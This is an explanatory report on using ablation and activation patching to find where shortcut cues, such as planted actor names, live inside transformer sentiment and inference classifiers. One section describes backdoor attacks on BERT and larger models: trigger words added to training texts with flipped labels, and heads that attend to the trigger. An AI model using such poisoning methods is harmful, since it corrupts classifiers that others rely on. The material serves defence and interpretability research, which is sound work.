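# Locating shortcut heuristics in text classifiers by ablating their components

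## Shortcuts, model components and what ablation measures

A text classifier is a program that gives each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Some reach high accuracy partly by using a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. A model that relies on a shortcut can fail on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. Researchers use *ablation* to find which part of a network carries a shortcut. They switch off one part, run the network again and compare the results.

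Suppose someone trains a sentiment classifier on film reviews, and nine in ten of the training reviews that mention an actor called Clara Voss are positive, because she happened to work on good films. The trained model then labels "Clara Voss cannot save this dull film" as positive. Explaining this mistake takes separate evidence for a correlation, a reliance and a location. The correlation between name and label is in the dataset, and we can count it without a model. The reliance is in the trained model, and we can test for it by changing only the name to another actor's and seeing whether the label changes. The location is the part of the network through which the name affects the output, and finding it takes an intervention inside the network.

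A correlation in the data does not guarantee that the model relies on it. A model can train on the positive Voss reviews and still classify by words such as "dull". If it does rely on the name, the name's influence may be spread across dozens of components that also do other work.

Accuracy on an ordinary test set reveals little about which cues a classifier relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance on pictures without it. At least three rules fitted the training data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the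 moons were smaller). All three rules score well on an *in-distribution* test set, whose examples resemble the training data, so accuracy on such a set cannot show which one the network learned. Telling them apart requires a *shifted* test set, in which the link between cue and label is broken or reversed.

Researchers use "shortcut" in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues use it for the learned rule, but it is clearer to use it for the cue and to call a simple rule that a model applies a *heuristic*. Heuristics can help or harm. "Dull means negative" works on most reviews, while "Voss means positive" works only as long as Voss keeps choosing good films. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three competing definitions of a shortcut: a feature that works on familiar data and fails under a shift, a feature whose link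 with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can overturn. Ablation studies mostly use the first, which researchers can check directly with a pair of test sets.

### Inside the classifier

The classifiers in this report are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector (a long list of numbers). Its layers then add to these vectors. An *attention head* copies information from some token positions to others, while an *MLP layer* processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a running sum, the "residual stream". Every head and MLP layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it, and the heads within a layer work in parallel.

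At the position where the model produces its label, then:

final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Apart from a rescaling step, the raw score for each label is a weighted sum of the numbers in this vector. The gap between two labels' scores, the *logit difference*, therefore splits into one direct contribution per head and MLP layer. One head might add 2 points towards "positive" because it has copied the name Voss to the final position, while another subtracts 1.5 because it has copied "dull". Heads and MLP layers can also affect the scores indirectly, because later layers take the sum as input. A head's whole effect can come through those later layers.

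A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a whole layer or a *sparse autoencoder feature*. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction in the model's activations that a separately trained network finds, and it is often easier to interpret than a head. A *subnetwork* is the part of the model that remains when some components are off. In their theory, Li and colleagues assume that a network contains one subnetwork for the shortcut and another, decoupled from it, for the real task. A researcher who ablates a trained classifier cannot assume that it contains two such separate subnetworks.

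How a model was made into a classifier also affects where its cues come from and how it fails under ablation. To make a *fine-tuned* classifier, developers add a small output layer with one score per label to a general language model, then continue training on labelled examples, so the weights absorb whatever cues the examples contain. A *prompted* classifier uses the language model with its weights unchanged. The user enters the review with a question and takes the model's most probable token as the answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored language models this way on six tasks. With prompting, there may be no labelled training set in which to measure the correlation between cue and label, because the cue comes from the general training text or from examples in the prompt. If ablation badly damages a two-label fine-tuned model, the model still returns one of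 its labels and scores near 50% on balanced data. A prompted model with similar damage may produce a token that is not a label and score zero.

### Zeros, averages and activations from another text

Switching off a component means putting something in place of its output, and the choice of replacement changes the question. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, give a useful decomposition. Write a head's output on text x as

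a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is its average over some reference dataset and δ(x) is whatever is particular to this text. *Zero ablation* puts 0 in place of a(x), and so removes both terms. It shows what happens when the component contributes nothing whatsoever. *Mean ablation* puts in μ and removes only δ(x), which shows what happens when the component contributes the same thing regardless of the text.

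Mean ablation seems better suited to studying a shortcut, since a cue that occurs in only some reviews should show up in δ(x). But the reference dataset needs to be chosen carefully because, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), mean ablation deletes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. An average over reviews that all mention Voss would preserve most of the name's effect. Park and colleagues used zeros instead because mean ablation could not distinguish two quite different groups of five heads in a pilot on competition mathematics. Ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

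*Activation patching* takes the replacement from another text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose two texts that differ in one respect, such as the Voss review and the same review with another actor's name.
2. Run the model on one of them and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other, but overwrite the chosen component's output with the saved one.
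4. See how far the scores move towards those of the text that supplied the activations.

Because the two texts are otherwise identical, a patch measures only the effect of the difference between them. With the pair above, it shows whether the component carries the effect of the name, and patching a component that responds only to "dull" has no effect. *Path patching* narrows the test further by passing the change along chosen connections only.

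The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Putting activations from the altered text into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal activations into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, disrupting one changes nothing, and if both are needed, restoring one changes nothing. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text, lists zero ablation as the fallback when no matched pair of texts is available.

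Patching and ablation can give conflicting results for the same component even when both are done correctly. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which contributions add up. A patch changes the output by the difference between a component's contributions on the two texts, while an ablation changes it by the component's contribution on one text. If two heads each contribute +2 on text A and −1 on text B, and nothing else contributes, the model scores A at +4 and B at −2. Patching one head's output from A into B raises B's score to +1 and flips the label, while zeroing that head on B raises the score only to −1 and leaves the label unchanged. Patching therefore suggests that either head can determine the label, while ablation suggests that neither is needed for it. Khemais tests the theory only on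 small transformers with synthetic tasks, but the result for additive networks doesn't depend on those experiments.

"We ablated the head" does not fully describe an experiment. Miller and colleagues list six choices that any ablation test involves, including the replacement value, the token positions and the size of the units ablated. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

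### States that never occur in normal use

During training, every layer adapts to sums that contain the output of all the components before it. Ablating a component may give later layers a kind of sum that never occurred in training, and some of the resulting damage has little to do with the information the component carried.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two effects of ablation. *Deletion* removes information about the text, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. *Spoofing* adds false information, because the replacement value makes the model treat the text like some other text or conflicts with the remaining components in a way that never occurred in training. To estimate how much spoofing contributes, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and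 John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which "John" should complete. For the median component, the least possible damage was 11% of the damage from zero ablation and 33% of the damage from mean ablation. They attribute all of the excess to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage from zero ablation on this task came from giving later layers an unusual input.

Zero is a very unusual value for some components, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that setting a component to zero can send a strong signal of its own. Using the component's mean activation instead is often less disruptive, but not always. In the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers activations from a randomly chosen text, since these occur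 naturally. That paper is best known for evidence of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one and hide its importance.

Activation values that each occur in normal use can combine into a state that does not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius r. A state that combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point lies 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The paper reports similar departures from normal states with three common intervention methods. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the direction of the change. Others activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, and the output can then appear to confirm a hypothesis for the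 wrong reason. A finding that holds under zero ablation, mean ablation and patching therefore deserves more trust than one that appears only under zero ablation.

### Helpful and harmful components

The basic measurement is simple. For a component c and a test set D,

effect of c on D = accuracy of the model without c on D − accuracy of the full model on D

A negative effect means that accuracy falls when the component is off, so the component is *helpful* on D. A positive effect makes it *harmful* on D. (Papers differ over the sign. Park and colleagues subtract the other way round, and Li and Janson use loss, where a higher number is worse.) The words "helpful" and "harmful" mean nothing until the test set is named, and for shortcuts two test sets are needed:

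| | Accuracy falls on the shifted set | Accuracy rises on the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy falls in-distribution** | Helpful on both: the component supports something that both sets require | Helpful in-distribution, harmful after the shift: a candidate carrier of the shortcut |
| **Accuracy rises in-distribution** | Harmful in-distribution, helpful after the shift: perhaps a component that works against the shortcut | Harmful on both: the component interferes with the task in either setting |

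The effect of ablating a component on in-distribution accuracy doesn't show how ablating it would affect accuracy on shifted data. Suppose the Voss classifier scores 92% on in-distribution reviews, and switching off either the head that carries the name or the head that carries "dull" lowers this to 88%. Both effects are −4 points because name and wording mostly point to the same label in these reviews, so either head can partly make up for the loss of the other. Now suppose the full model scores 60% on a shifted set in which Voss appears mainly in bad films. Without the name head it might reach 81%, and without the "dull" head 41%. The effects are now +21 and −19 points, although they were equal on the in-distribution reviews.

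The top right cell can be misleading. On a balanced set where the cue always points to the wrong label, a model that relies on the cue might score 20%. Any damage severe enough to reduce the model to guessing will raise that score to 50%, a gain of 30 points that doesn't help locate the shortcut. The in-distribution score reveals such damage because it also drops towards 50%. The evidence that a component carries a shortcut is convincing when removing it greatly improves the score on the shifted set and only slightly lowers the in-distribution score.

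Small effects are also hard to interpret because the effect is the number of texts that the ablation corrects minus the number that it makes wrong, divided by the size of the set. An effect of zero can mean that no prediction changed, or that fifty improved and fifty got worse. Many studies therefore also report the logit difference, which can change even when no predicted label does.

The top left cell is less informative than it looks, because a component whose removal hurts sentiment classification may be necessary for every task. Li and Subramani identified the heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks, in five language models, and switched them off. For most tasks, this hurt performance more than switching off a random control set of the same size and make-up. But switching off the components found for a different task hurt almost as much. The average gap was 0.7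 percentage points with one method of finding the components and 5.4 with another. Individual MLP neurons were more specific to a task, but the important ones varied so much from example to example that they were a poor description of the task as a whole.

### Single heads in BERT

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, an early systematic study of head ablation, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested whether transformers need all their heads. The study did not examine shortcuts. One of their two models was BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, set the variables to zero one at a time, and measured accuracy after each removal.

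Michel and colleagues found that they could remove most heads individually with little change in accuracy, and that removing some raised it. With 144 heads to test, a few small rises would occur by chance, and the paper does not examine what those heads were doing. Cutting a single layer down to its one best head lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and no layer's loss was statistically significant at the 1% level. When they removed heads across the whole network, about 40% could go before accuracy fell noticeably, and after that it dropped sharply. A near-zero effect from removing one head therefore doesn't prove that the head does nothing, because accuracy may depend on it once other heads are gone.

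Kadem and Zheng (2026) overstate these figures in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They credit Michel and colleagues with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads are removable, but Michel and colleagues report up to 40% on MultiNLI and 50–60% on three further tasks. Michel and colleagues also found that only 8 of 96 heads made a significant difference, and that half of those 8 did harm, but this was in a translation model, not BERT.

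Michel and colleagues also came close to the two-by-two table. They repeated the single-head removals on MultiNLI's "mismatched" validation set, which draws on kinds of text absent from training, and found that the effects of removing a head on the matched and mismatched sets correlated at above 0.5. They concluded that the most important heads matter on both. But a change of genre, such as from fiction to letters, does not necessarily break the link between a particular cue and the label, so a head that carried a shortcut could look just as useful on the mismatched set.

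### Planted shortcuts and challenge sets

To fill in the right-hand column of the table, a researcher has to know what the shortcut is. One way is to plant a cue in the training data, choosing how often it goes with each label, and then test the trained model on data where the cue is absent or points to a different label. The stars and moons dataset was a small test of this kind, and it shows that a model may not learn a cue just because it is in the data. The dataset offered two unintended cues, location and size, and the network learned location. A researcher who had planted the size cue and then searched for the component that carried it would have been looking for something the network had not learned. Before ablating anything, a researcher therefore has to swap the cue and check whether the predictions change.

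The other way is to start from a *natural* shortcut, one that models already use, and build a *challenge set* of examples on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. A well-known one is HANS, which targets the heuristic that shared words mean entailment. Models can do badly on such sets. Geirhos and colleagues cite a language model that appeared to have learned to reason but dropped to chance once the superficial correlations were removed from its dataset.

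Planting a cue lets the researcher control which texts contain it and how strongly it predicts the label, and train a second model without it for comparison. Planted cues are less realistic, however, since a single conspicuous name may be far easier to trace through a network than a shortcut learned from millions of ordinary sentences. Challenge sets test for shortcuts that models learned without planting, but a model can fail on them for unrelated reasons, such as odd phrasing. Their labels can also mislead. If every review in a set is negative and mentions Voss, ablating any component that pushes towards "positive" will raise the score, whether or not that component responds to her name. Telling these cases apart requires positive reviews that mention her and negative ones that do not.

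In either kind of test, the researcher knows the cue in advance but not which heads should carry it. The researcher therefore checks a proposed component by ablating it and observing how the classifier behaves. With the component off, changing the name should no longer change the label, but "dull" should still count against the film.

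## Actor names planted in movie reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built a classifier much like the one that relies on the name of the fictional Clara Voss. They planted actors' names in film reviews so that the names predicted the labels, then trained a model on the reviews. They traced the names' influence to a few attention heads and switched those heads off, which removed most of the shortcut. Because they had planted the names themselves, they knew what a working method should find at each step.

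### The ActorCorr reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues control which actors appear in which reviews in their dataset, ActorCorr, so that one actor's name appears mainly in positive reviews and another's mainly in negative ones. The classifier is GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, fine-tuned to label reviews positive or negative. To test how much the classifier relies on the names, they put the "positive" actor in negative reviews and the "negative" actor in positive ones, and measured how much accuracy fell.

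Two settings determine how useful a name is as a cue. *Frequency* is the share of training reviews that contain the name. *Purity* is the share of those reviews that have the label the name is meant to predict. If a name occurs in 72 reviews and 54 of them are positive, its purity is 75%, and a model that relies on the name alone gets the other 18 wrong. In a balanced dataset, a name with 50% purity doesn't help predict the label. A name with low frequency may still predict the label perfectly, but the model has few examples to learn from. Eshuijs and colleagues varied both settings to control how much the classifier could gain from using the name.

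The paper's text mistakenly gives the default frequency as 0.03%. The cue occurs in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, which is 0.3%. Even though the cue is this rare, misleading names lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average in the model that Eshuijs and colleagues later ablated.

This would barely change accuracy on an ordinary test set. If the names appeared there at the same rate, in 0.3% of reviews, and always pointed to the wrong label, a 30-point loss on those reviews would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

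### Checking that the model learned the cue

A drop in accuracy on altered reviews does not by itself prove that the model learned the planted cue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, had already worked out a protocol for this problem. Their interest was in *salience methods*, which score each word of a text by its importance to the prediction. To grade such a method, one has to know which words really were important. The protocol has six steps:

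1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Take a real dataset and add synthetic examples: real texts with special tokens inserted and the label set by the shortcut. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary texts.
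4. Verify that the second model uses the shortcut.
5. Have each salience method rank the words.
6. Count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

Step 4 tests both models on the all-shortcut test set. The model trained on mixed data should score close to 100%, which would show that it learned the rule. The model trained on the original data should score at chance, which would show that nothing else in those texts reveals the label. Bastings and colleagues used two sentiment datasets and one of toxic comments, with three types of shortcut in each. Their BERT models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the all-shortcut sets, while the models trained on the original data all scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts dropped by at most 0.6 points.

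Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, so the cue had no prior meaning and always predicted the label. Their synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger, so about one training text in six was synthetic. ActorCorr plants real names at a more realistic frequency, more than fifty times lower. This makes it a better imitation of an accidental shortcut, but GPT-2 was pretrained on text that mentions famous actors and may already associate some of them with praise or ridicule. The second test therefore matters more for real names than for invented tokens. If a classifier trained without the planted correlation also does poorly on the misleading reviews, the planted correlation can't be the whole explanation.

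### Path patching, step by step

Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the components that carry the name. They took a review with a shortcut name and made a counterfactual copy with a neutral name, one that does not predict either label. With ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through every later layer, which reveals the head's total effect but not its route. Path patching restricts the change to one connection at a time, between a *sender* and a *receiver*:

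1. Run the classifier on both reviews and save the output of every head and MLP layer.
2. Pick a sender. For the first pass, make the receiver the final logit difference.
3. Run the shortcut review again, giving the sender the output it had on the neutral-name review. Hold the other components at their saved outputs for the shortcut review, so that the change reaches the receiver directly or not at all.
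4. Record how far the logit difference moves towards its value on the neutral-name review.
5. Do this for every possible sender and keep those with the largest effects.
6. Make those components the receivers and repeat the search among the components before them. Now the change enters the receiver's input, the receiver recomputes its output, and the logit difference shows how much that mattered.

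As a hypothetical example, suppose "Clara Voss cannot save this dull film" gets a logit difference of +0.5, which is wrongly positive, and the same review with a neutral name gets −1.5. The name then adds 2 points. Patching one late head's direct connection to the output lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.7, so this head contributes 1.2 of the 2 points, or 60%. In the second pass, patching an early MLP layer's connection into that head lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.5, so 1 point of the head's 1.2 depends on that MLP layer's output.

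In the ActorCorr classifier, the first pass identified attention heads 11.2, 10.10 and 10.6, which are in the last two of the twelve layers (the number before the dot is the layer, counting from zero). The second pass identified an early MLP layer that feeds these heads. This suggests that the early layer turns the name into a signal about the label at the name's position, and that the late heads carry this signal to the position where the classifier produces its answer.

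Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making premature decisions, which fits the structure of GPT-2, where heads can copy information only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at the position of "Voss" can reflect the words before her name, but not "dull", which comes afterwards. If the push towards "positive" already exists at that position, it is premature in the sense that it formed without the rest of the review. The rest of the review can still affect how strongly the model uses that push, because how much a late head attends to the name depends partly on the final position, where the model has processed the whole review.

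Finding components with large effects doesn't show that they account for the whole behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested the *circuit*, the set of components they had found together with the connections between them, for *faithfulness*, which is how much of the effect it reproduces by itself. The usual measure is a ratio:

share restored = (score with the circuit restored − score with the neutral name) ÷ (score with the shortcut name − score with the neutral name)

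The circuit restored 57% of the effect in one condition and 69% in the other, where 100% would mean it accounted for the whole effect. That is a large share for so few components. The late heads are the main route for the name, but other parts of the network account for the remaining 43% and 31%.

### From a head back to a word

Path patching only works if the name is known in advance, since someone has to write the neutral version. Developers often don't know what the shortcut is, so Eshuijs and colleagues proposed *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA). It starts from a head that pushes the prediction towards a label and works back to the tokens responsible.

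The method follows from the way a head builds its output. At the final position n, a head gives each position j an attention weight A(n, j), and the weights add up to 1. It also transforms the vector at each position, x(j), by multiplying it by two of its weight matrices, here combined as W. Its output is the weighted sum

output = A(n, 1) · x(1)W + A(n, 2) · x(2)W + … + A(n, n) · x(n)W

Let d be the direction in the final vector that raises the score for "positive" relative to "negative". Leaving aside the rescaling step and constant terms, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is its output multiplied by d. Since the output is a sum over positions, so is the contribution, and each position gets its own share:

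score of token j = A(n, j) × (x(j)W · d)

The first factor is how much the head attends to the token, and the second is how far the information copied from that token pushes towards "positive". Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on "Voss", where the push is +3, 0.2 on "dull", where the push is −2, and the remaining 0.2 on words with no push. "Voss" then scores +1.8 and "dull" scores −0.4, so the head contributes +1.4. Attention alone would rank the tokens, but it would not show that they push in opposite directions, or that a heavily attended token such as a comma can contribute nothing.

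HTA scores each position rather than each word. By layer 10, the vector at a position also contains information from the words before it, so if an earlier head has copied the actor's name to the next word's position, HTA will attribute the name's effect to the next word. The derivation also covers only a head's direct contribution to the output, so a head that affects the output mainly through other heads will get low scores for tokens that matter a great deal.

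Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two established salience methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and found it effective at detecting the planted names. LIME hides random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from an uninformative baseline input to the real text and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. Both methods explain the final prediction, which combines the name's influence with that of every other word in the review, whereas HTA explains what particular heads contribute. A name that dominates those heads therefore stands out even when the model gets the label right for other reasons.

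It is less clear how much this counts against LIME and Integrated Gradients, because both depend heavily on their settings. Bastings and colleagues measured each method's precision, the share of planted tokens that it ranks at the top. For BERT on long film reviews with a single planted token, the precision of Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.21 to 0.99, depending on the baseline input and on whether they applied it to the model's raw scores or its probabilities. LIME's precision on the same reviews was 0.91 or above when it replaced hidden words with an "unknown" token. The best method for BERT was the length of the gradient at each word, which many researchers had thought too crude. Its precision was 0.87 or more on every combination of dataset and shortcut. In an LSTM, an older type of network, its precision was only about 0.5 on most of the two-token shortcuts, so a ranking of salience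 methods on one model and one kind of cue may well not apply to another.

HTA also has an advantage if the user already knows which heads to score, because heads found by patching a known name are very likely to identify that name. The top heads differed between Eshuijs and colleagues' own classifiers, so a user cannot assume that head 11.2 is the right one to score in another model. A fair test of HTA as a detector would use heads chosen without knowledge of the cue.

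### Switching the heads off

Switching off the heads cut the average accuracy loss from misleading names by about 80%, from about 30 points to 6. It nearly eliminated the shortcut for one actor, with under 1 point of loss remaining, but left a serious loss of about 11 points for the other.

The unevenness has at least two possible explanations. The second name may reach the output partly by a route outside the ablated heads, which would fit the incomplete faithfulness scores. Or ablating the heads may have tilted the model slightly towards one label in all reviews. A tilt towards "positive" would correct errors on positive reviews that mention the "negative" actor, but not on negative reviews that mention the "positive" one. Comparing the ablated model's errors on positive and negative reviews with neutral names would distinguish the two explanations, since only the tilt would show up there.

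A circuit that restores only 57% or 69% of the name's effect can account for 80% of the accuracy loss because accuracy depends only on whether each label is right. In the invented example, the review's wording contributes −1.5 and the name +2, which gives the wrong label at +0.5. Removing 60% of the name's contribution brings the score to −0.7, which corrects the label even though 0.8 points of the name's influence remain. Another review with milder wording, at −0.5, would still be mislabeled at +0.3. Accuracy can therefore make an ablation look more complete than it is, and the logit difference is a better measure of the influence that remains.

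A head's position also affects how well ablation measures its importance. Self-repair can come only from later components, and head 11.2 has just one MLP layer after it. Heads 10.10 and 10.6 are also followed by the heads of layer 11, so ablating each one alone may understate its importance.

The ablation result comes from little data. The accuracies before ablation match those of a single classifier, whose two actors were Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage. One trained model and one pair of names are enough to prove that a shortcut sometimes runs through a few heads that can be switched off, but not to show how often this happens.

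*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports a related result for toxicity classifiers. The researchers attacked fine-tuned classifiers with small changes of wording, used activation patching to find the heads that the attacks exploited, and set those heads to zero. Across six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy improved on attacked texts and held up on clean ones. Because the attacks exploited whatever cues they happened to find, the study supports the general approach but doesn't show that any particular shortcut was located in those heads.

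### Pruning heads in backdoored BERT models

Security researchers had run a similar experiment three years earlier. In a *backdoor* or Trojan attack, an attacker plants a shortcut by adding a trigger word to some of the training texts and changing their labels. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained many such sentiment classifiers in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. In one of their examples, adding "Entirely" to the front of a glowing review turns the prediction negative.

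Lyu and colleagues found that some attention heads that normally concentrate on one kind of token, such as a strongly emotional word or a punctuation mark, switch to the trigger when it appears. Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of the backdoored ones had at least one head that switched from a separator token (a full stop, a comma or one of BERT's special markers) to the trigger, compared with 1% of the clean ones. When the researchers pruned the heads that switched, accuracy on reviews containing the trigger rose by 22 to 32 points, depending on the dataset. They were surprised that most of the gain came from heads that normally attend to separators and very little from heads that attend to emotional words. They suggest that the separator heads mattered more because there were more of them. Pruning had the strongest effect in the last three layers, much as in the ActorCorr classifier.

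The 31-point gain still leaves the backdoored IMDB models less accurate than guessing on triggered reviews. They got about 97% of these reviews wrong before pruning, so accuracy rose from roughly 3% to 34%, while guessing would give 50%. The trigger therefore still works most of the time, and some of the improvement could come from general damage, which pushes any badly wrong model towards 50%. This is plausible because the pruning was drastic. Lyu and colleagues removed each drifting head's output and also the matching part of the running sum that normally bypasses the head, and an average IMDB model had about 26 drifting heads out of 96. The test measured accuracy on triggered reviews. Ruling out general damage would also require measuring accuracy on clean reviews after the same pruning, and the effect of pruning 26 heads at random.

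Lyu and colleagues say they meant the pruning as a study of the mechanism, not as a defence. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a later method that keeps the suspicious heads, gradually aligns them with heads that look safe, and then fine-tunes them. The paper reports that this eliminates the backdoor while preserving the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

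### Larger models and more diffuse shortcuts

No one appears to have published a replication of the ActorCorr experiment on a larger model. Larger models do learn planted correlations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has more than sixty times as many parameters as the GPT-2 classifier, on reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. The model lost accuracy when the correlation was reversed. But the study examined how instructions during training could prevent the shortcut, and did not look for the heads responsible for it.

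Studies of backdoors in larger models did examine attention heads, but their results differ. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating individual heads in critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the success of several triggers by 38% to 60%. The ablation forced the head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding text. Single heads therefore mattered a great deal, but the paper's method deliberately makes different backdoors cluster together in the network, which may concentrate their effects in fewer places.

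Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger planted during pre-training causes a switch to another language. They compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in representing the output language in normal use. The lists shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when shared heads are divided by all heads on either list. Switching off the trigger's heads in such a model would therefore also remove heads it needs for ordinary text. Similarly, the heads that process "Voss" in ActorCorr might also process words such as "dull".

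The most detailed contrast is in *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), which examines a shortcut that nobody had planted. The paper studies Laya, a decision model about three times the size of the GPT-2 classifier. Laya takes a text, a question and several answer options, and scores each option. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, which is supposed to define it. To test whether Laya relied on the names, Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another option's description. The released model then followed the name in 53% of cases and the description in 30%.

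Khan and colleagues ablated all 448 heads of a fine-tuned version one at a time, ranked them by their effect on the shortcut, and then removed the top ones together. They also tried a narrower intervention. Laya reads each option's score at a special marker token, and they blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name, in four layers in the middle of the network, leaving everything else those heads do in place. They chose the heads and layers on two sets of questions and measured the shortcut on two others:

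| Intervention | Follows the misleading name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Ten random heads ablated | 73.6% | 90.2% |
| Top ten heads ablated | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top eighty heads ablated | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Attention from markers to names blocked, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

Ablating heads works badly here. Removing ten heads, about the same share of this network as three of GPT-2's 144, barely reduces the shortcut. Removing eighty reduces it substantially but wrecks the model. Blocking one type of connection in four layers works far better and does almost no damage to the model. The shortcut is located in a set of connections that run through dozens of heads, and because those heads also do other work, ablating whole heads cannot isolate it. A researcher who had tried only heads might have concluded that the shortcut had no specific location.

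Khan and colleagues also found that attention did not reveal which heads mattered. Across all 448 heads, a head's attention to the names had almost no correlation (0.01) with the effect of ablating it. The backdoor study may have the same problem, because Lyu and colleagues used drifting attention to choose which heads to prune.

Another of their models shows that a shortcut can stop affecting behaviour while its route stays in place. They trained it with some of the names moved onto other descriptions, and it followed misleading names only 11% of the time. When they blocked its attention to the descriptions, the rate went back up to between 56% and 58%. The training had strengthened the competing signal from the descriptions and left the connection to the names intact.

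### How far a planted name resembles a natural shortcut

An actor's name is an unusually convenient cue because it sits at one place in the text, a researcher can swap it without changing anything else, and HTA can locate it. Many shortcuts have no single location. Bastings and colleagues tested two slightly harder types, a token that counts only when another is present and a pair of tokens whose order determines the label. Several salience methods that did well on single tokens did much worse on these. In an LSTM, one method found the single token in film reviews every time, but its precision dropped to 0.35 when the cue depended on a second token. A cue such as "the two sentences share most of their words" doesn't belong to any one token, so a method that scores individual words can at best highlight all the shared words.

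It is also uncertain how often sentiment classifiers pick up shortcuts that nobody planted. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes a short piece of code to detect each one. Statistical tests identify which patterns correlate with a label, and editing texts to remove those patterns shows whether the classifier's prediction changes. On two standard sentiment datasets, including IMDB, the search found patterns that correlated with the labels but none that the classifiers exploited. However, Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

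The search may miss rare cues because it looks for patterns in a sample of 5,000 training texts and discards patterns that occur too rarely. At ActorCorr's default frequency, the planted cue would appear in about 15 of those texts, but a cue that rare was enough to lower a classifier's score on misleading reviews by 30 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, and confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training, relied on six. The patterns included words shared between the two sentences, which go with entailment, and negation words, which go with contradiction. Negation words misled only BERT, because RoBERTa did not rely on any of the cues for contradiction.

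## Word overlap in inference and paraphrase classifiers

A classifier that compares two sentences can learn to treat shared words as a sign that the sentences agree. This shortcut is harder to trace than the actor-name shortcut because it was not planted and is not tied to a single word. Ablating a few late attention heads removed most of the actor-name shortcut, but in the best-studied case of word overlap, ablating heads that match the shared words made the classifier rely on the shortcut more often.

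### MultiNLI, HANS and PAWS

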